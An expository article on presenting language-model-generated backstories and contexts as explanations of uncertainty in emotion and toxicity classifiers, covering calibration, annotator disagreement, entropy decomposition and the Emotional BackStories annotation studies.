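# Generated Context as an Explanation of Uncertainty in Text Classifiers

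## What generated backstories are and what they are meant to show

A generated backstory is a language model's short account of what could have happened before a given text. Text classifiers are programs that sort texts under labels such as emotions or kinds of abuse. A classifier has to give the sentence "The loudspeaker suddenly malfunctioned and went silent" a single label, although it is unclear what the person saying it felt. One proposal is to show backstories beside the classifier's decision, each describing a situation in which a particular label fits. Users could then see other ways to understand the text and judge how far to rely on the label.

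*Disambiguation of Emotion Annotations by Contextualizing Events in Plausible Narratives* (Schäfer and Klinger, 2026) contains four backstories for the loudspeaker sentence, each for a different emotion. In the backstory for guilt, a friend has asked the speaker to set up the sound for a charity event. The previous technician left a mess, time is short, and the speaker skips some of the safety checks. Shortly before the start, the friend mentions how many people are counting on the event, and then the loudspeaker fails. In the backstory for relief, the speaker is giving a talk to a large crowd, and a faulty sound system blasts the speaker's voice at a painful volume. The audience cover their ears while the technician chats with someone and does nothing, and then the loudspeaker fails. In the backstory for fear, the loudspeaker at a wilderness camp warns of toxic air. In the backstory for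 pride, a sound engineer is waiting for a real test of a new backup system.

Generated context is any text by a language model that describes a situation in which the classified text might have occurred. A backstory is a generated context in the form of a short narrative of what happened before the text. A reading is an interpretation of a text that supports a particular label, so the loudspeaker sentence has a guilt reading and a relief reading. The two stories also illustrate a contextual counterfactual, in which the text stays the same but a different situation makes another label fit. Schäfer and Klinger assume that people who read the sentence on its own fill in a situation from their knowledge of the world, and suggest that most would then choose surprise.

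### What a classifier's score leaves open

A classifier usually assigns each label it knows a number between 0 and 1, called the classifier score. It then chooses the label with the highest score, or any label whose score passes a threshold. OpenAI's moderation service, which developers use to detect harmful content, works this way. For each text, it returns an overall flag, along with a yes or no and a score for each category (harassment, hate, violence and so on). OpenAI describes the score as the model's confidence that the text contains that kind of content, and advises developers to treat it as one signal for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

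Other providers define this kind of score differently. Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, remains active until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A GitHub user quotes its documentation as defining a toxicity score of 0.8 to mean that eight out of ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. A score of 0.5 would then mean that people are evenly divided, whereas under OpenAI's definition it would mean that the model is moderately confident, even though people might all agree about the comment.

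A classifier is calibrated when its scores match outcomes, so that about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 have the label. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, write this condition as P(Ŷ = Y | score of Ŷ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1, where Ŷ is the label with the highest score and Y is the correct label. The condition applies to groups of cases and doesn't restrict what makes any single case doubtful.

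Suppose a well-calibrated emotion classifier gives "guilt" a score of 0.5 on each of 100 texts, so about 50 of them should have that label. Perhaps 50 texts plainly express guilt, 50 plainly do not, and the classifier cannot distinguish them. Perhaps every text omits a decisive fact that would point to guilt in half of the texts. Or perhaps readers who know all the facts still split evenly over every text. The scores and calibration are the same in all three cases, but the user should get a better classifier in the first, find out what happened in the second, and accept that people differ in the third.

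Calibration usually also assumes that each text has one correct label. Tao and colleagues tested this assumption by simulating three groups of cases. Annotators (the people who label the data) agreed completely on two of the groups, but on the third, 70% chose one label and 30% chose another. The researchers trained a classifier on the majority labels and then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant. The average gap between scores and majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%. However, the gap measured against the label of a randomly drawn annotator rose from 6.26% to 9.64%, because the correction had pushed the scores for the contested group closer to certainty.

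Tao and colleagues address this by fitting the correction to the full distribution of annotators' labels. On four benchmarks, two with real annotators and two with synthetic medical labels, their best method reduced the gap by 55–87% relative to temperature scaling. The user then gets a confidence score that better reflects how often annotators chose the label, such as 0.7 when seven in ten did, but the score doesn't explain what in the text led the other three to choose differently.

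### Missing facts, divided readers and weak models

Missing-context uncertainty is doubt about a text's label that knowing more about the situation would resolve. "Don't bother coming in tomorrow" is a kind message if the recipient is ill and an alarming one if the recipient has just quarrelled with the boss. A reader who knows which of these happened can label the message.

Reader disagreement occurs when readers who have the same facts label a text differently. For example, two guests at a birthday party hear a joke about the host's age. Both know the host and the person who told the joke, and both know that the two are old friends, but one guest finds the joke affectionate and the other finds it rude.

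Model uncertainty comes from the classifier's limited training or ability, not from the text. A classifier trained only on American product reviews might give "I was chuffed to bits" a score of 0.5 for joy, though British readers would easily recognize the joy.

*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) concerns language models that classify reports of events in West Africa. When unidentified armed groups attack a village, the report may fit more than one category, and more training would not supply the missing identities. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the input. Epistemic uncertainty lies in the model, as when it changes its label for a clear-cut event because somebody reworded the report in a slanted way. An analyst who cannot separate the two cannot tell whether a changed label means the new wording pushed the model over a real boundary between categories or the model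 was unstable all along.

Annotators can disagree about most of the texts in a dataset. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 Instagram comments that most annotators had judged to be cyberbullying and that had a single most common severity grade (mild, moderate or severe). Five people had labelled each comment. All five chose the same grade for only 4.1% of the comments, and they split three to two on 28.6%. A majority vote gives a comment the same label whether the annotators split three to two or all agreed.

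The annotators had the earlier comments in the thread and a rubric with examples, so vague instructions are an unlikely cause. But they were crowd workers who presumably did not know the people involved, and severity depends partly on relationships and intent. Some of the apparent reader disagreement in these data may therefore be missing-context uncertainty. Vote counts do not separate the sources of disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the formulation of the task and the annotators, and notes that these sources interact.

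For backstories, the most important distinction is between missing facts and differing views. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, a position paper on evaluating models for subjective tasks, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call an input ambiguous when the information needed to judge it is incomplete, and polyphonic when several valid perspectives on it coexist. One of their ambiguous examples includes the phrase "take this bitch out", which may be a threat that uses a slur or an offer to take out a dog. Their polyphonic example is "I hate boomers". Its meaning is clear, but people disagree about whether boomers count as a target of hate speech. "Wow, they are such a great community" is both ambiguous and polyphonic, because it may be sincere or sarcastic, and people who read it as sarcastic may still disagree about how serious it is.

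Polyphony is close to reader disagreement but narrower, because annotators with the same facts can also disagree when one of them misreads the text. A backstory with a dog in it settles the first example, but a backstory about who said "I hate boomers", and to whom, does not settle whether a generation can be a target of hate speech. If the doubt about a text is mostly of this second kind, a user who reads a set of backstories could wrongly conclude that one more fact would resolve it.

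Khurana and colleagues set out seven desiderata for models that deal with subjective input. One is that a model should recognise which type of subjectivity an input contains and why. The last is that it should express subjectivity to users without hampering their experience. They examined the experimental set-ups of 64 papers and found none that studied how to express subjectivity to users. Only one explicitly tested whether a model could generate and recognise the different interpretations of an ambiguous text, and it did so for textual inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. The literature search was not exhaustive and a single author coded each paper, so they may have missed a few relevant studies. Still, researchers seem to have put far more work into predicting a range of opinions than into presenting it to users. Khurana and colleagues also warn that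 a response listing every perspective can overload the user, as a display of thirteen backstories for thirteen emotions certainly would.

### How a backstory differs from other explanations

Most explanations of a classifier's decision are about the classifier. Word highlights mark the words that raised or lowered the score, which might include "malfunctioned" in the loudspeaker sentence. A written rationale is a sentence or two giving a reason for the label, such as that equipment failures usually upset people. A minimal-edit counterfactual changes as few words of the text as possible to get a different label from the classifier. Replacing "suddenly" with "mercifully" might change the loudspeaker sentence's label from surprise to relief. The relief backstory is meant to produce the same change of label without altering the sentence.

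Explanations of this sort can be judged by their faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what caused the classifier's output, and their plausibility, the degree to which they seem reasonable to a person, whether or not they are faithful. A developer can check a highlight for faithfulness by deleting the highlighted word and rerunning the classifier. Written rationales are harder to check, because a language model can compose a sensible reason for almost any label.

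XAIstories are most like backstories, since a language model writes both as narratives. In Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), *Tell Me a Story!*, the language model GPT-4 receives the output of an existing explanation method and retells it in prose. The paper uses two such methods, SHAP, which calculates how much each feature of a case contributed to the prediction, and a counterfactual method for images. In one example, a classifier had mistaken a lighthouse for a missile, and blurring a cloud in the picture changed the classifier's label. GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch, but this was conjecture, since the counterfactual method had shown only that blurring the cloud changed the label.

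Martens and colleagues showed 66 people without data-science training a table of features, a prediction and a story that GPT-4 had written from the SHAP values. The participants found the story a convincing interpretation in 93.2% of cases, but they did not see the SHAP values, so they could judge plausibility but not faithfulness. Thirty-six data scientists who did see the values found the stories convincing in 77.8% of cases. Five of them objected that the stories rested on assumptions that need not be true, and one of these five complained of "postulating beyond the facts". In the published story about a rejected loan applicant, GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lives in their own house, although the input data listed them as renting.

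The stories did help people understand the SHAP results. In a further survey, 68 people answered questions about credit decisions, sometimes with a story and sometimes with a SHAP chart. They picked the correct summary of the reasons for the model's decision 83.8% of the time with the story and 33.8% with the chart. They correctly answered how changing two features would affect the decision 64.7% of the time with the story and 48.5% with the chart. The difference on a third comprehension question was not significant. When participants made the credit decision themselves, their choice matched the model's 44.1% of the time in both conditions.

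A backstory describes the situation around the text. The classifier that labels the loudspeaker sentence receives only seven words, and the charity event plays no part in its calculation. However plausible the story is, it doesn't show how the score arose. The researcher has to run the classifier again with the story included to see whether it affects the score. Even then, the story alone may produce the label, since skipping safety checks before a friend's big event suggests guilt whether or not a loudspeaker fails. The researcher can check for this with a context-only test, which classifies the generated context without the original text.

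### The proposal and its three claims

Schäfer and Klinger make their proposal in the conclusion of their paper. Backstories, they write, can help to "clarify uncertainties and probabilities in automatic classifications", to communicate a model's decisions and to demonstrate alternative interpretations. The paper proposes this use without testing it. Crowd workers labelled the emotion in events with and without backstories, and a language model did the same, but no participant saw a classifier's decision with a backstory next to it. The proposal contains three separate claims:

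- The context changes how people read the text.
- The context changes the classifier's output.
- Seeing the context helps users.

Annotation studies can test whether a context changes how people read a text. Researchers collect labels for the text alone and for the same text in the context, then compare them. If the context clarifies the text, annotators should also agree more often. A common measure of agreement among several annotators is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

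In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) ran a rather extreme test, using 200 sentences from collections of odd or impossible statements. Sixteen crowd workers rated how much sense a sentence made on a scale from 1 to 7, first alone and then with a context generated by one of two small language models. The average rose from 3.87 to 5.33 with contexts from one model and from 3.85 to 5.38 with the other. The ratings were noisy, and because the same person gave both ratings in succession, some workers may have raised the second simply because a context had appeared. Even so, an increase of about one and a half points is large.

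The same result is a reason for caution in using contexts as evidence of uncertainty. Both annotators gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" the lowest rating, but it reached 6 with a context in which lightning made the figures in a portrait seem to run. If a language model can find a setting for that sentence, then a backstory for a label shows only that someone can imagine the label fitting, not that the reading is likely. Any statement of uncertainty also requires calculating how much weight each context deserves.

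Evidence about how backstories affect human readers does not show how they affect a classifier. A backstory that changes every reader's mind might leave the classifier's output unchanged, while a single emotional word in a story that readers find irrelevant might change it. If the output changes, the context-only test is still necessary to find out whether the text contributed anything. The change also does not show that the original score of 0.5 came from a conflict between two such situations.

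Backstories benefit users if they lead to better decisions. A content moderator who reads a harmless backstory beside a flagged comment might look up the conversation before removing the comment, which would help if the flag was wrong but waste time if it was obviously right. Ratings of how convincing or interesting a story is do not measure whether decisions improve. In the XAIstories surveys, people liked the stories and understood the model better, but agreed with its credit decisions no more often with stories than with a chart. The main danger is overreliance, or accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A moderator who sees only the backstory that supports the classifier's label may accept a mistaken label more readily than one who sees only a score of 0.5.

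## From a set of contexts to a statement of uncertainty

A set of contexts can express uncertainty only if each context has a weight, which is its probability given the text, and a score for the text in that context. For example, suppose a classifier must label the message "You people never change" as toxic or not toxic. Friends might say it at a reunion, a stranger might write it in reply to a post about an ethnic group, or a fan might write it about a team that has lost again. The table gives an illustrative weight and toxicity score for each context.

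| Situation | Weight | Toxicity score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among friends at a reunion | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| In reply to a post about an ethnic group | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| About a losing team | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.44 |

The last column adds up to 0.44, which is the toxicity score when nobody knows the situation. With x for the text, y for the label and c for a context, the calculation is:

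p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Here p(c | x) is the weight of a context, p(y | x, c) is the score of the text in that context, and Σ_c sums the products over all contexts. The formula is the law of total probability, which requires that the contexts do not overlap and together cover every possible situation. A real list therefore needs a remainder category for situations nobody thought of.

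The average describes none of the three situations. A moderator who knew what had happened would see 0.1, 0.9 or 0.3, and could probably act easily on at least the first two.

### How much doubt the context would remove

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. For a yes-or-no label with score p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. It is 0 for a score of 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 bit for a score of 0.5. A score of 0.44 has an entropy of 0.99 bits, so the label is nearly as uncertain as a coin toss.

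This total has two parts:

H(Y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · H(Y | x, c) + I(Y; C | x)

The sum over contexts is the average entropy within contexts, which measures how much doubt would remain on average after someone learned the context. I(Y; C | x) is the mutual information between the label and the context, which measures how much doubt learning the context would remove on average.

In the example, scores of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an entropy of 0.47 bits, and a score of 0.3 has 0.88 bits. Their weighted average is 0.5 × 0.47 + 0.4 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.51 bits. The remaining 0.48 bits are missing-context uncertainty.

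A different text could score 0.44 in every context. A polyphonic text such as "I hate boomers" might come close. Its total entropy would also be 0.99 bits, but its average entropy within contexts would be the same, so knowing the context removes none of the uncertainty. Finding the original conversation would not help a moderator. The classifier gives both texts the same score, so only the contexts and their scores show the difference.

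The same reasoning applies to a single context. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) expresses the effect as a share by dividing the reduction in entropy by the entropy without the context. Learning that "You people never change" came from a reunion, or that it concerned an ethnic group, would remove 53% of the uncertainty. Learning that it concerned a losing team would remove only 11%, because a score of 0.3 is still uncertain.

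### Input clarification ensembling

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) first applied this split to language models in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. They wanted to know whether a model's uncertainty about an answer came from the question or from the model. For a question such as "Who is the president of this country?", a language model wrote several clarifications, such as a note that "this country" refers to the US. The answering model then received the question with each clarification in turn. They sampled ten answers at a time, grouped those with the same meaning and used the frequency of each group as its probability. They then averaged these probabilities over the clarifications and split the entropy of the average into the two parts above.

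The design reverses that of deep ensembles, an older technique in which researchers train several models on the same task and average their predictions. Disagreement between those models points to gaps in what they learned, whereas Hou and colleagues keep one model and vary the input, so disagreement points to gaps in the input. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Key and colleagues, 2021) uses ensembles in a minimal-edit method, looking for edited inputs on which the entropy of the averaged prediction is low.

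They treat the average entropy within clarifications as an estimate of model uncertainty, assuming that ambiguous input is the only other source of uncertainty. That assumption may be adequate for factual questions, but readers also disagree about toxicity labels. The 0.51 bits in the example therefore combine reader disagreement with model uncertainty, and the calculation cannot separate the two.

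Hou and colleagues tested whether the part of the uncertainty attributed to missing context was larger for ambiguous questions than for clear ones. They used 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators had marked the ambiguous ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher value than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing would give 50%. Their method scored 71.7% with clarifications from GPT-4, while the other methods scored between 53.6% and 55.4%. With the dataset's own clarifications, it scored 89.8%, so the method was limited more by GPT-4's clarifications than by the way it calculated uncertainty.

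They also propose showing users the clarifications when the uncertainty is high, so that users can choose the one they meant. They tested this only indirectly, by counting how often the model's answers included the intended one, and the count rose with the number of clarifications. These users know what they meant by their questions, but a moderator has the harder task of finding out what someone else meant by "You people never change."

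### Methods that followed

Hou and colleagues assign one number to the whole input, so a user cannot tell from it what to clarify. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) divides the part of the uncertainty that comes from missing context among the ambiguous phrases. This is hard because the phrases interact. In "The man in the suit walked into the bank", clarifying that the man is a bank robber also rules out a riverbank. How much uncertainty each phrase accounts for therefore depends on which phrase the user clarifies first.

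Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, solve this by averaging over every possible order. If clarifying "You people" removes 0.40 bits when it comes first and 0.20 bits when it comes after "never change", its share is 0.30 bits. "Never change" gets the remaining 0.18 of the 0.48 bits that the two remove together.

Lee and colleagues query the model only about fully clarified inputs, then average the resulting distributions to calculate those for partly clarified and unclarified inputs. Querying the model separately about all three might have given inconsistent answers, and a clarification could have seemed to add uncertainty on average.

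In the toxicity example, the total uncertainty also has to come from the weighted average score of 0.44, not from the score for the bare message. Suppose a classifier scores the bare message at 0.95, which has an entropy of 0.29 bits. Subtracting the average of 0.51 bits within contexts would leave −0.22 bits of missing-context uncertainty, which is meaningless.

Lee and colleagues reran Hou and colleagues' method with GPT-4 on AmbigQA and obtained an AUROC of 60.7%, against 65.8% for their own method. On AmbiEnt, a dataset of ambiguous sentences for textual inference, Hou and colleagues' method scored 55.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while Lee and colleagues' method scored 77.7%. The older method's ability to recognise ambiguity evidently depends a good deal on the task and the set-up.

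Other researchers separate the sources of uncertainty differently. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that turn clinical questions into database queries, and distinguishes uncertainty about what the question means from instability in the results once the meaning is fixed. A high level of the first calls for a better question, and a high level of the second for a review of the output. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on Hou and colleagues' clarifications with a different uncertainty measure for free-form answers, a refinement that a classifier with fixed labels hardly needs.

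*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) measures three sources of uncertainty separately: ambiguous input, gaps in the model's knowledge and randomness in how the model generates an answer. The paper does not claim that the three add up to a total, since an ambiguous question can also make the generated answers more random. It measures ambiguity by paraphrasing the question and checking whether the answers differ. This tests whether the answers depend on wording, not whether context is missing. The paraphrase "You lot are always the same" leaves the audience as unclear as the original does, so a classifier could give every paraphrase a score of 0.44 and the measure would find no ambiguity.

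*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) infers the source of a model's uncertainty without rewriting the input, using the spread of the model's answers to the original question. This may be enough for a diagnosis, but it produces no contexts to show a user.

### One story per label or free sampling

A language model can generate the contexts in two ways. In label-by-label generation, the model is given a label and writes a story that fits it. Schäfer and Klinger do this for each of their thirteen categories, using a prompt that contains the event and the emotion the story should lead to. In free sampling, the model writes what might have happened before the text without being given a label. Hou and colleagues similarly request clarifications without specifying an answer.

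Label-by-label generation cannot show how likely a reading is, because the developer fixes the number of stories per label in advance. Suppose a developer requests one toxic and one harmless story for every message and weights them equally. If the stories work as intended, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 whether the message is "You people never change", "Good morning, everyone" or a death threat. The entropy split would also attribute 0.53 bits to missing context for every message. With thirteen emotions and one successful story for each, every text would appear to fit every emotion equally well.

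Naming the label in the prompt can also add context that the text doesn't suggest. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) warns that a language model may invent hateful context when the prompt asks it to relate the context to hate speech. One post warned that becoming a "groyper", a follower of a far-right movement, ruins lives. After the researchers added a long passage about groypers and their ideology, the classifier labelled the post as hateful.

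A check can remove some bad stories. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) ask a model to list every plausible answer to an ambiguous question and to write one clarification per answer. They then have the model answer each clarified question several times, and keep an answer only if the model gives it reliably. For "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", the model should answer Sterling Holloway when the clarification specifies the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson when it specifies the 2016 film. The check made the lists considerably more accurate, but it also removed a few valid answers.

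Tang and colleagues point out that their method finds the set of answers but not their relative likelihood. They also treat two clarifications as equivalent if they lead to the same answer. With only two labels, this would merge the reunion and losing-team contexts into a single "not toxic" context, although a moderator might find the difference useful.

The method in *Mimicking How Humans Interpret Out-of-Context Sentences Through Controlled Toxicity Decoding* (Trusca and Allein, 2025) falls between the two approaches. It generates several interpretations of a sentence, using a toxicity score to adjust the model's choice of words as it writes. If one interpretation is milder than the sentence, the method steers the next to be harsher, and vice versa. The steering therefore creates some of the variety, so the variety is little evidence of how uncertain the sentence is.

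The human interpretations used as a model are more informative. The scores of people's interpretations had an average standard deviation of 0.05 for sentences with toxicity scores below 0.2, compared with 0.23 for sentences above 0.8. A high score for a sentence therefore doesn't mean that people read it in the same way.

Free sampling can provide weights. A developer might ask a language model 100 times for a situation in which somebody wrote "You people never change", then group similar stories and count them. If 40 involve an ethnic group, the estimated weight is 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.05. However, free sampling can miss rare situations. A situation with a true weight of 0.05 has a 36% chance of being absent from 20 samples. Label-by-label generation can fill in a rare but serious reading, though its weight must come from another source.

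The counts reflect how often a language model writes a kind of story, not how often the situation occurs, and drawing more samples does not fix this. The right weights also depend on where the text comes from. Among all messages on a platform, reunions might outnumber hostile replies. Among messages that users have reported, hostile replies might have a weight of 0.7, reunions 0.2 and losing teams 0.1. The average is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.68. The stories and the scores under them are unchanged, but with a threshold of 0.5 the label changes from not toxic to toxic, and the missing-context part falls from 0.48 to 0.39 bits. A sample of real messages with their threads would be a better source of weights than generated stories, however many are drawn.

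### Why a classifier's score can differ from the average

Hou and colleagues define the model's prediction as the weighted average, so the formula holds by construction. An existing classifier instead scores the bare text in one step, without listing contexts, and ordinary training doesn't force that score to equal the weighted average of its scores across contexts.

One reason for a gap is that models tend to settle on a single reading. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests sixteen methods of measuring uncertainty on five language models, using 539 clear questions and ambiguous versions from which GPT-5 and human annotators had removed a decisive detail. The uncertainty estimates were too low for the ambiguous versions, and all sixteen methods were worse at identifying unreliable answers when the test included these versions.

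Van Buuren found the same problem in a test of 400 questions with and without the passage that contained the answer. For 41 of them, the model was always right with the passage but gave the same wrong answer every time without it. When asked what AFC stands for, it answered "Asian Football Confederation" nearly every time, although the passage was about American football. A model can therefore score as confident even when it lacks context it needs. If the same model also supplies the contexts, it may produce only ones about Asian football, and the calculation will not show that any context is missing.

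In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measured the gap directly in seven recent language models. In one problem, a newspaper and other sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The newspaper may be careful or careless, and its track record gives some evidence about which. Potash asked in separate calls for the probability of closure, the probability that the newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure if it is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers satisfy the law of total probability: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

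The models' answers were often inconsistent. Potash measured the gaps in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50%. The average gap ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, were off by less than two percentage points on average. Some of the inconsistency came from the wording of the question. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but when Potash reworded the question, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, while Gemini's tended to persist. Asking several times and averaging the answers would therefore help with GLM's gaps but not Gemini's.

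Large gaps were a sign of mistakes. When the gap exceeded 0.5, a model's direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the gap was at most 0.1. Some of this is inevitable, because two numbers that are far apart cannot both be right. Which one was wrong depended on the model. When the gap was large, the weighted average was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Over all cases, it was closer less than half the time for every model, so replacing a classifier's score with the average is not a safe default.

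Suppose that a classifier scores "You people never change" at 0.70, against an average of 0.44. The gap is 1.09 in log-odds, more than twice Potash's threshold for a large one. Several explanations are possible:

- The weights are wrong. A weight of about 0.73 for the hostile reply, with the losing team still at 0.1, would give an average of 0.70.
- The list lacks a hostile situation that occurs often.
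- The wording of the stories changes the scores. A warm description of old friends may lower the score however hostile the message is.
- The classifier reacts to the phrase "you people", perhaps because it was common in toxic training examples.

Rewriting the stories in neutral language, sampling more situations and checking against real threads can narrow these down. Potash's problems had a complete list of possibilities and known correct answers. There is less reason to expect consistency from a classifier trained on short comments and then given four-sentence stories, so its gaps may well be larger. A small gap doesn't prove correctness either, since the score and the average can share the same error.

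### A display for the example

Nobody appears to have tested a display with all of these elements on moderators. For "You people never change", it could look like this, with the decision at the top and the rest below it:

| Element | What the moderator sees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and score | Not toxic, 0.44 | Calculation, with a threshold that somebody chose |
| Contexts, with the score under each | Old friends at a reunion: 0.1. Reply to a post about an ethnic group: 0.9. Complaint about a losing team: 0.3. | Calculated scores for situations that somebody selected |
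| Estimated weights | About 50%, 40% and 10% | Calculation from samples, or judgement |
| Notice | "A language model invented these situations. They are not evidence of what happened." | A fact about how the contexts arose |
| Fact that would settle the case | "What was this message replying to?" | Calculation and judgement |

The decision line shows the classifier's own score, because that score produced the label. In this example, it equals the weighted average. If the two differed as much as 0.70 and 0.44 do, the display should report the disagreement or leave out the weights, since the contexts would not explain the score.

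The developer calculates the score under each context by running the classifier on the message together with the story. Choosing the stories takes judgment. Three is a reasonable maximum, and they should include the most probable situation and, to guard against overreliance, at least one that would change the decision. If there is room for only two, the story about the losing team is the obvious one to drop, with a line added to state that other situations make up about 10%.

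The weights are the least reliable part. A figure such as "41.7%" implies too much precision, so a rounded figure is better, and a range is better still. For example, if the hostile reply had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.4, the overall score would be 0.68. A designer who has only stories generated label by label should show no weights and describe the stories as possible readings. Even good estimates may not help, because users do not always respond to confidence figures as designers intend.

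The notice has to appear beside the stories, not on a help page. A vivid reunion scene is easy to mistake for a report of real events, and a moderator could then blame or excuse a real person for something a language model made up.

For the last element, the developer can calculate how much doubt different questions would remove. Asking whether the message replied to a post about an ethnic group would remove 0.46 of the 0.48 bits on average. Asking whether it was about a losing team would remove less than 0.01, because the answer would probably be no, which would not rule out either of the two main situations. Lee and colleagues give a medical example. In a simulated consultation, a patient called their phlegm "pretty dark", and the method marked the phrase as ambiguous because it could mean either infection or blood. The doctor then asked whether there was any blood.

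Choosing a question that someone can answer takes judgement. A moderator can usually open the thread, but may have no way to learn whether two users are old friends. "What was this message replying to?" is therefore a better question than "Are these people friends?", even if either answer would settle the case. If the thread is available, the real context should replace the generated ones and the classifier should run again. Otherwise, the 0.48 bits of uncertainty remain, and the platform needs a rule for messages it cannot resolve.

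## Annotation studies of emotion: the Emotional BackStories data

Schäfer and Klinger's Emotional BackStories dataset, which contains the loudspeaker sentence, provides the most direct evidence on whether backstories change how people read a text. It consists of 1,000 short events, each with one backstory for each of 13 categories: anger, boredom, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, pride, relief, sadness, shame, surprise, trust and no emotion. A backstory has four sentences, and the event follows as the fifth. Crowd workers labelled a sample of the events and stories, and a language model labelled all of them.

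### Generating and checking the stories

Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote both the events and the stories. To get varied events, Schäfer and Klinger paired ten types of occasion with 100 objects each and asked for one very short sentence about each pair. The loudspeaker sentence came from the pair "competition" and "communication tools". Crowd workers rated 100 of the events on scales from 1 to 5 and found them plausible (4.32) and only moderately vague (2.50). Schäfer and Klinger did not select events for their ambiguity, so some events left little doubt for a backstory to resolve.

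For each story, the model had to imagine that the event had made it feel a particular emotion, and then describe four things that happened just before. The instructions required that only the final event trigger the emotion and that the four earlier ones evoke other emotions. Schäfer and Klinger compared three methods:

- **One prompt.** The model receives the event, the emotion and all the requirements at once.
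- **Plan and construct.** The model explains a scenario in which the event would cause the emotion and sets it out as a series of events. In a further step, it condenses these into four very short sentences.
- **Plan, construct and revise.** The model also rereads its plan and its draft, comments on how the draft could fit the plan better, and rewrites the four sentences.

The planned stories average 49 words, the one-prompt stories 70, and the revised stories 79. In the planned guilt story for the loudspeaker, the speaker decides "to skip some of the safety checks to meet the deadline". The revised version adds that time was running out and that many people were counting on the event.

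Schäfer and Klinger measured coherence with a shuffle test. A smaller Llama model calculated the probability of each story's five sentences in their original order and in 29 random orders. The score is 1 − r/30, where r is the rank of the original order. If order made no difference, the average would be about 0.48. The one-prompt stories averaged 0.75, the planned ones 0.77 and the revised ones 0.84. A score of 0.84 puts the original order about fifth out of 30. The test detects whether the sentences build on one another, but a story with an absurd premise can still score well. Crowd workers rated the one-prompt and revised stories as almost equally realistic (3.56 and 3.52 out of 5), so better coherence did not make the stories seem more realistic.

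A story that names its emotion would make the labelling trivial. Only the revision step forbids the model to name emotions, and the one-prompt guilt story mentions "temporary relief". Schäfer and Klinger took the 100 most frequent nouns in the stories for each emotion and listed those that were frequent only for that emotion. No emotion's name appears in its own list. The distinctive nouns mostly describe situations, such as "grandmother" and "photo" for sadness, "trash" and "smell" for disgust, and "supplier" and "traffic" for relief. However, a list of nouns misses adjectives such as "angry", and it cannot detect stories that suggest the emotion without naming it, such as one where a camp beside a toxic waste site suggests fear before any loudspeaker fails.

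### Agreement among readers

For the main test with people, Schäfer and Klinger used ten events, one from each type of occasion. Workers on Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, read either an event alone or a complete five-sentence story, and chose the emotion that the author most likely felt at the end. Three workers labelled each of the 130 one-prompt stories and 130 revised stories, for a total of 780 labels, but no one labelled the planned stories.

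Readers agreed less about the stories than about the bare events. Fleiss' kappa was 0.24 for the events alone, 0.15 for the one-prompt stories and 0.19 for the revised stories. The measure has this form:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same text the same label. Pₑ is the share that would match if annotators picked labels at random, in proportion to how often each label occurs overall. For the revised stories, Pₑ is 0.107, based on the label totals in the paper. A kappa of 0.19 therefore means that two people who read the same revised story chose the same emotion about 28% of the time (P ≈ 0.28), compared with 24% for the one-prompt stories.

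The instructions to the model may be part of the reason. They required the four earlier events to evoke other emotions, so a worker who judges the whole story may choose a different emotion than a worker who judges only its last event. For some combinations of event and emotion, there may also be no backstory that makes the emotion fit.

Schäfer and Klinger themselves argue that an event may not be able to evoke all 13 emotions, whatever precedes it, so the comparison should include only the stories relevant to each event. On this basis, they report that 10 of the 13 revised stories per event made the emotion clearer to annotators, and conclude that backstories do clarify emotions for readers.

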